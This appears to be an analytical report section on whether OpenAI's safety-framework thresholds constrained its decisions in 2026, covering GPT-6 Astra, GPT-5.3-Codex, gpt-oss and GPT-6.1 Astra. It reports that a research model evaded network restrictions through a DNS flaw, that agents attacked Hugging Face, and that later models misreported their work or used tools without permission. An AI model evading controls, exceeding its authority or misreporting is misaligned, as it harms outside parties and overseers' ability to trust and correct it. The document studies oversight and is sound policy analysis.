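For a Critical model, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, pointed out that OpenAI had not specified any when it wrote that rule the same month. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached Critical before it had done so. The revision OpenAI promised in August is not among the posts on its *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November.

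OpenAI stopped the work on Astra that failed its new controls and continued the work that passed. This complied with the framework if the new controls amounted to a Critical standard. OpenAI could argue that they did, since the rule doesn't require it to publish the standard or write it into the framework. However, on 18 August OpenAI said it had defined stronger requirements over the preceding weeks and had started to implement them. A strict reader could conclude that the framework required OpenAI to stop all development of Astra until it had finished defining them.

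OpenAI also had less freedom to wait for proof than it had with ChatGPT agent. The framework requires OpenAI only to start working on safeguards if a model seems likely to reach High, but if OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical, it must add safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. OpenAI's finding that it "cannot rule out" Critical is weaker than a forecast, but by 7 August it had strong test results and expert opinions suggesting the model would reach that level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the framework requires safeguards even for internal deployment, and that OpenAI paused workloads until they complied.

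The limit on development is much older than Astra. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, allowed the company to continue developing a model only if its risk was High or lower after safeguards. OpenAI wrote this 32 months before it had a model that might be Critical, so it can hardly have chosen the limit to match security work that it was about to finish.

OpenAI defined the Critical capability level long before it made plans for Astra, but it didn't specify the safeguards required at that level until it was making those plans. By then it had a model that needed them, and it could choose controls that it was able to put in place within weeks. Anthropic did something similar but less extreme with ASL-3, where the general requirement was old but the detailed standard was recent.

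OpenAI released Astra 27 days after it announced the finding, so the finding delayed the launch by at most about four weeks. OpenAI's posts give no original launch date, and the delay may have been much shorter. Some smaller experimental training runs were still on hold on 1 September. The restriction on advanced cyber features lasted longer than the launch delay. OpenAI planned to open these features to a wider group of defenders after the initial testers, and in November it released a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, for authorised research into software flaws.

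### Whether OpenAI would have acted anyway

The break-in at Hugging Face gave OpenAI a strong reason to tighten its security, whatever its framework required. It had already disconnected some research work from the internet and begun rebuilding its isolation systems. A company in that position would probably have been careful with a model that was even better at hacking. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI stressed that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the incident. That is believable given the dates, although OpenAI had an obvious interest in presenting the measures as foresight.

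In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. It decided against a general release largely because of the model's skill at cyberattacks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and the system card for Mythos Preview states that the policy did not require this decision.

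Anthropic, a close competitor, restricted a model with similar skills at considerable commercial cost, although no threshold required it to. OpenAI would therefore probably have limited Astra's advanced cyber features without a threshold too. It also had an example to follow, since Anthropic had already shown customers and investors that a developer could sell such a model to a small group first. The restriction on Astra therefore fails the test for an unwanted action, even though the framework required strong protection against misuse.

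The comparison is less helpful for the internal restrictions. Anthropic limited what outsiders could do with Mythos Preview, which is weak evidence of whether a developer would stop its own researchers from using a promising model. OpenAI's researchers had reasons to object, because they lost computing time and had to move their work to new systems one workload at a time. The public would not have known if OpenAI had let them continue. OpenAI also wrote a rule specifically for development at this level, and it changed its monitoring on the day it reported the finding.

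The extra monitoring and some of the paused Astra work are therefore the best public evidence that a threshold forced a developer to do something it did not want to do. These measures burdened OpenAI, the framework required protections of this kind, and OpenAI would probably have been less strict, or slower, without the rule. It is hard to estimate how much less strict, because the break-in only weeks earlier may also have prompted the measures. The evidence for the threshold's effect would be much stronger if OpenAI had stopped the same work on 7 August without a break-in.

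The threshold delayed OpenAI by a few weeks at the highest estimate. Downs and colleagues' work on treaties predicts that weakly enforced promises can lead parties to accept sacrifices of about this size, so the Astra case doesn't show that OpenAI would accept a delay of a year.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A requirement may change nothing if the developer reads it narrowly. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its High cyber rating required. These safeguards were meant to protect against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. The group argued that OpenAI had also broken California law, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

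OpenAI denied this. It read the framework as requiring these safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber skills with "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

OpenAI's framework lists the risks of a High cyber model in one column and the required safeguards in another. The reference to long-range autonomy is in the risk column, in a passage on models that might escape OpenAI's controls. The safeguards column calls for protection against misalignment in "large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. A separate entry on long-range autonomy also calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any tracked area. OpenAI could answer that this entry applies only to models with long-range autonomy, but the entry doesn't include that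 limit.

OpenAI's position is harder to reconcile with the list of arguments it may use in such a report. One of them is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. If a lack of autonomy meant that OpenAI needed no safeguards against misalignment, it would have little reason to list this as a way of showing that the safeguards are sufficient. The more natural reading is that OpenAI should write the report and make that argument in it. The text seems to favor the critics, but the requirement applied to large-scale use inside OpenAI, so a public release alone would not have broken it.

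The case shows that OpenAI could settle an unclear requirement in its own favour and launch on schedule. It doesn't show that the safeguards were too burdensome for the company to accept, because OpenAI had time to prepare. Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025), a Bloomberg news brief, reported in December 2025, two months before the launch, that the company was planning as though its new models could reach High in cybersecurity. A report arguing that the model lacked autonomy would also have taken fairly little work.

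The narrow reading may have delayed broader monitoring. In August, OpenAI disclosed that its earlier monitoring had not covered all the training and testing in which models used tools. If, from February, OpenAI had required misalignment safeguards for every High cyber model, it might have extended the monitoring sooner and been quicker to notice the agents that attacked Hugging Face. This is speculative, because the framework did not prescribe this kind of monitoring and OpenAI could have met the requirement in other ways.

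### The open-weight release that High would have stopped

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models whose weights anyone could download. Under OpenAI's framework, releasing weights can require a new assessment, and testers should consider further training when they estimate what an attacker could do.

If OpenAI had rated either model High in biology, it would almost certainly have had to cancel or redesign that release. Once a model runs on someone else's computer, OpenAI can't monitor it or revoke access, and the user can remove its refusals with further training. A High rating would also have required strong security controls for the weights, which would serve little purpose once the weights were public.

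This threshold could have had a very large effect. To test the larger model against it, OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as good as possible at biology and cyberattacks, as a well-equipped attacker might. They reported that it still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had classified as below High, and that it added little to what other open-weight models could already do. OpenAI had postponed the release in July to allow more safety testing. Altman said at the time that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out.

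The postponement had a downside, and the framework at least required OpenAI to test the model. But Altman described the release as irreversible, which would have been a good reason for more tests even without a framework. The threshold probably influenced how OpenAI tested the model, and it might have stopped the release if the results had been different.

The result also depended on the disputed classification of o3. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss, even though the agent performed much like o3 on most biology tests. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about o3, a score somewhat below o3's would have supported publishing the weights much less strongly. OpenAI therefore had a reason to avoid a High rating for o3 beyond the burden of safeguards on o3 itself, but this doesn't mean that it kept o3 below High to protect the open-weight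 release.

### Pauses after the agents' escapes

OpenAI paused training again in September 2026, after a research model in training got around its network restrictions on the 20th. The model used a flaw in the setup of DNS, the internet's address system, to obtain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家 on a document OpenAI published in November. Some work may have stayed paused for longer, since Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported on 17 November that training had only recently resumed, after OpenAI cut its models off from the internet.

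Both accounts link the pause to security rather than to a new capability finding. The framework may still have required part of the pause. OpenAI must review whether its safeguards are sufficient when it finds evidence that one isn't working, and a Critical model needs sufficient safeguards throughout development. If any of the paused models were Critical, the fact that a model had just got past the network restrictions would be a good reason to doubt that those safeguards were sufficient. But the framework only names a review as the response to a failed safeguard, and OpenAI went further by stopping work on its most capable models as a group.

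*Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame about an Axios investigation, reports that Anthropic delayed a stage of pre-training to strengthen safety. Pre-training is the phase in which a model first learns from large amounts of data. Anthropic had also temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access. It described these as safety measures and did not attribute them to a threshold. By the time of the delay, Anthropic no longer had a commitment to pause, having dropped it in February.

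These pauses cost money and delayed work, but neither company needed a framework to see the problem. A model that breaks out of its test environment can attack outside companies, prompt investigations and damage its developer's own systems. Even a developer that cares only about its business would want to fix that. Another embarrassing incident is a much more immediate threat than public anger over a broken pledge.

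### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, its next flagship model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained why in a Wall Street Journal interview that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. She said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models affected by the training pause.

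Jain did not cite a capability threshold. The problem was how the model behaved, and a capability threshold concerns what a model can do. In November, according to Exame, OpenAI wrote that it had postponed the model to have more time to meet its safety criteria.

OpenAI might have been unable to release GPT-6.1 Astra under its own framework, but it gave no sign that it reached its decision that way. GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, so the more advanced GPT-6.1 Astra very likely was too. For a Critical model, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient, and one argument it can use is that the model reliably follows instructions. That argument is harder to make for a model that exceeds its authority.

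OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withhold the model. Altman told CNBC that the decision was a normal business one, because the model would not have been good for users. Few customers want an assistant that misreports its work or uses tools without permission. Withholding it still put OpenAI at a significant competitive disadvantage, since Anthropic had a strong new model on the market and OpenAI did not release another Astra model of that class for almost two months. But if Altman is right, OpenAI would have withheld the model even without a framework.

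Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. This resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, though it may have been much milder. OpenAI seems to have weighed each model's faults as a whole, since a rule against any decline in honest reporting would have stopped both models.

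GPT-6.2 Astra also crossed a threshold without much consequence. It was the first model OpenAI released with a High rating in AI self-improvement, which roughly means that it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a good mid-career engineer would. At this level, the framework requires only High-standard security. OpenAI had already put stricter controls around Astra models because of their cyber skills, so the new rating added no security requirements. OpenAI also increased its monitoring and checked the model's alignment, which the rating did not require.

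### What restraint without a threshold suggests

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, without citing a threshold. Each decision was probably at least as big a sacrifice as delaying GPT-6 Astra's launch. If developers will give up this much when no threshold applies, a critic can reasonably say that OpenAI would have been careful with GPT-6 Astra even without one. The events of 2026 strengthen the argument that companies pause only when "they'd have wanted to anyway".

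But most of the restraint that no threshold required followed problems the developer had already seen. Agents had broken into another company, a research model had got around a network restriction, and GPT-6.1 Astra had misbehaved in tests. Capability thresholds are meant to make a developer act before anything goes wrong. OpenAI paused Astra work on 7 August because of what the model might be able to do, before it had attacked anyone. Mythos Preview is better evidence for the critics, because Anthropic restricted it mainly for its capabilities and had no cyber threshold that required this.

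Defenders offer another explanation, that the frameworks created the tests and review bodies that made this restraint possible. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is one such body. After the Astra finding, OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that an Astra model must pass before employees can use it widely. If those tests exposed the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, the Critical threshold contributed to OpenAI's decision, even though OpenAI didn't mention it.

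That sequence is plausible, but nothing OpenAI has published confirms it. Jain referred to alignment tests without saying which ones, and did not say whether the Safety Advisory Group had recommended withholding the model. OpenAI also tested for safety before it had a framework. It hired outside experts to attack GPT-4 and published the results in March 2023, nine months before the framework's first version. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for cyber skills even though no threshold required it to. Developers would have done some testing without frameworks, though the tests might have carried less authority to stop a launch.

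To show that the review bodies mattered, defenders would need a case in which product staff wanted to release a model and a body created by the framework persuaded the company's leaders not to. If the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on GPT-6.1 Astra, that could be such a case. It would support the framework's procedures more than its thresholds, because a company can keep its tests and reviewers while making its thresholds easy to meet.

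By late November, both companies were discussing much stricter limits, including keeping their strongest models internal and stopping the training of more advanced ones, but neither had announced a general halt. Exame reports that employees told Axios some unreleased models were harder to control and might never reach the public. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until developers have reliable ways to control them.

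Keeping models in-house would change which thresholds matter. Most of the misuse safeguards in the frameworks apply before an external release, so they would place little constraint on a developer that never released its model. Requirements to protect the weights would still apply, and so would OpenAI's rule for Critical models, because it covers development. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company does not eliminate the risk.
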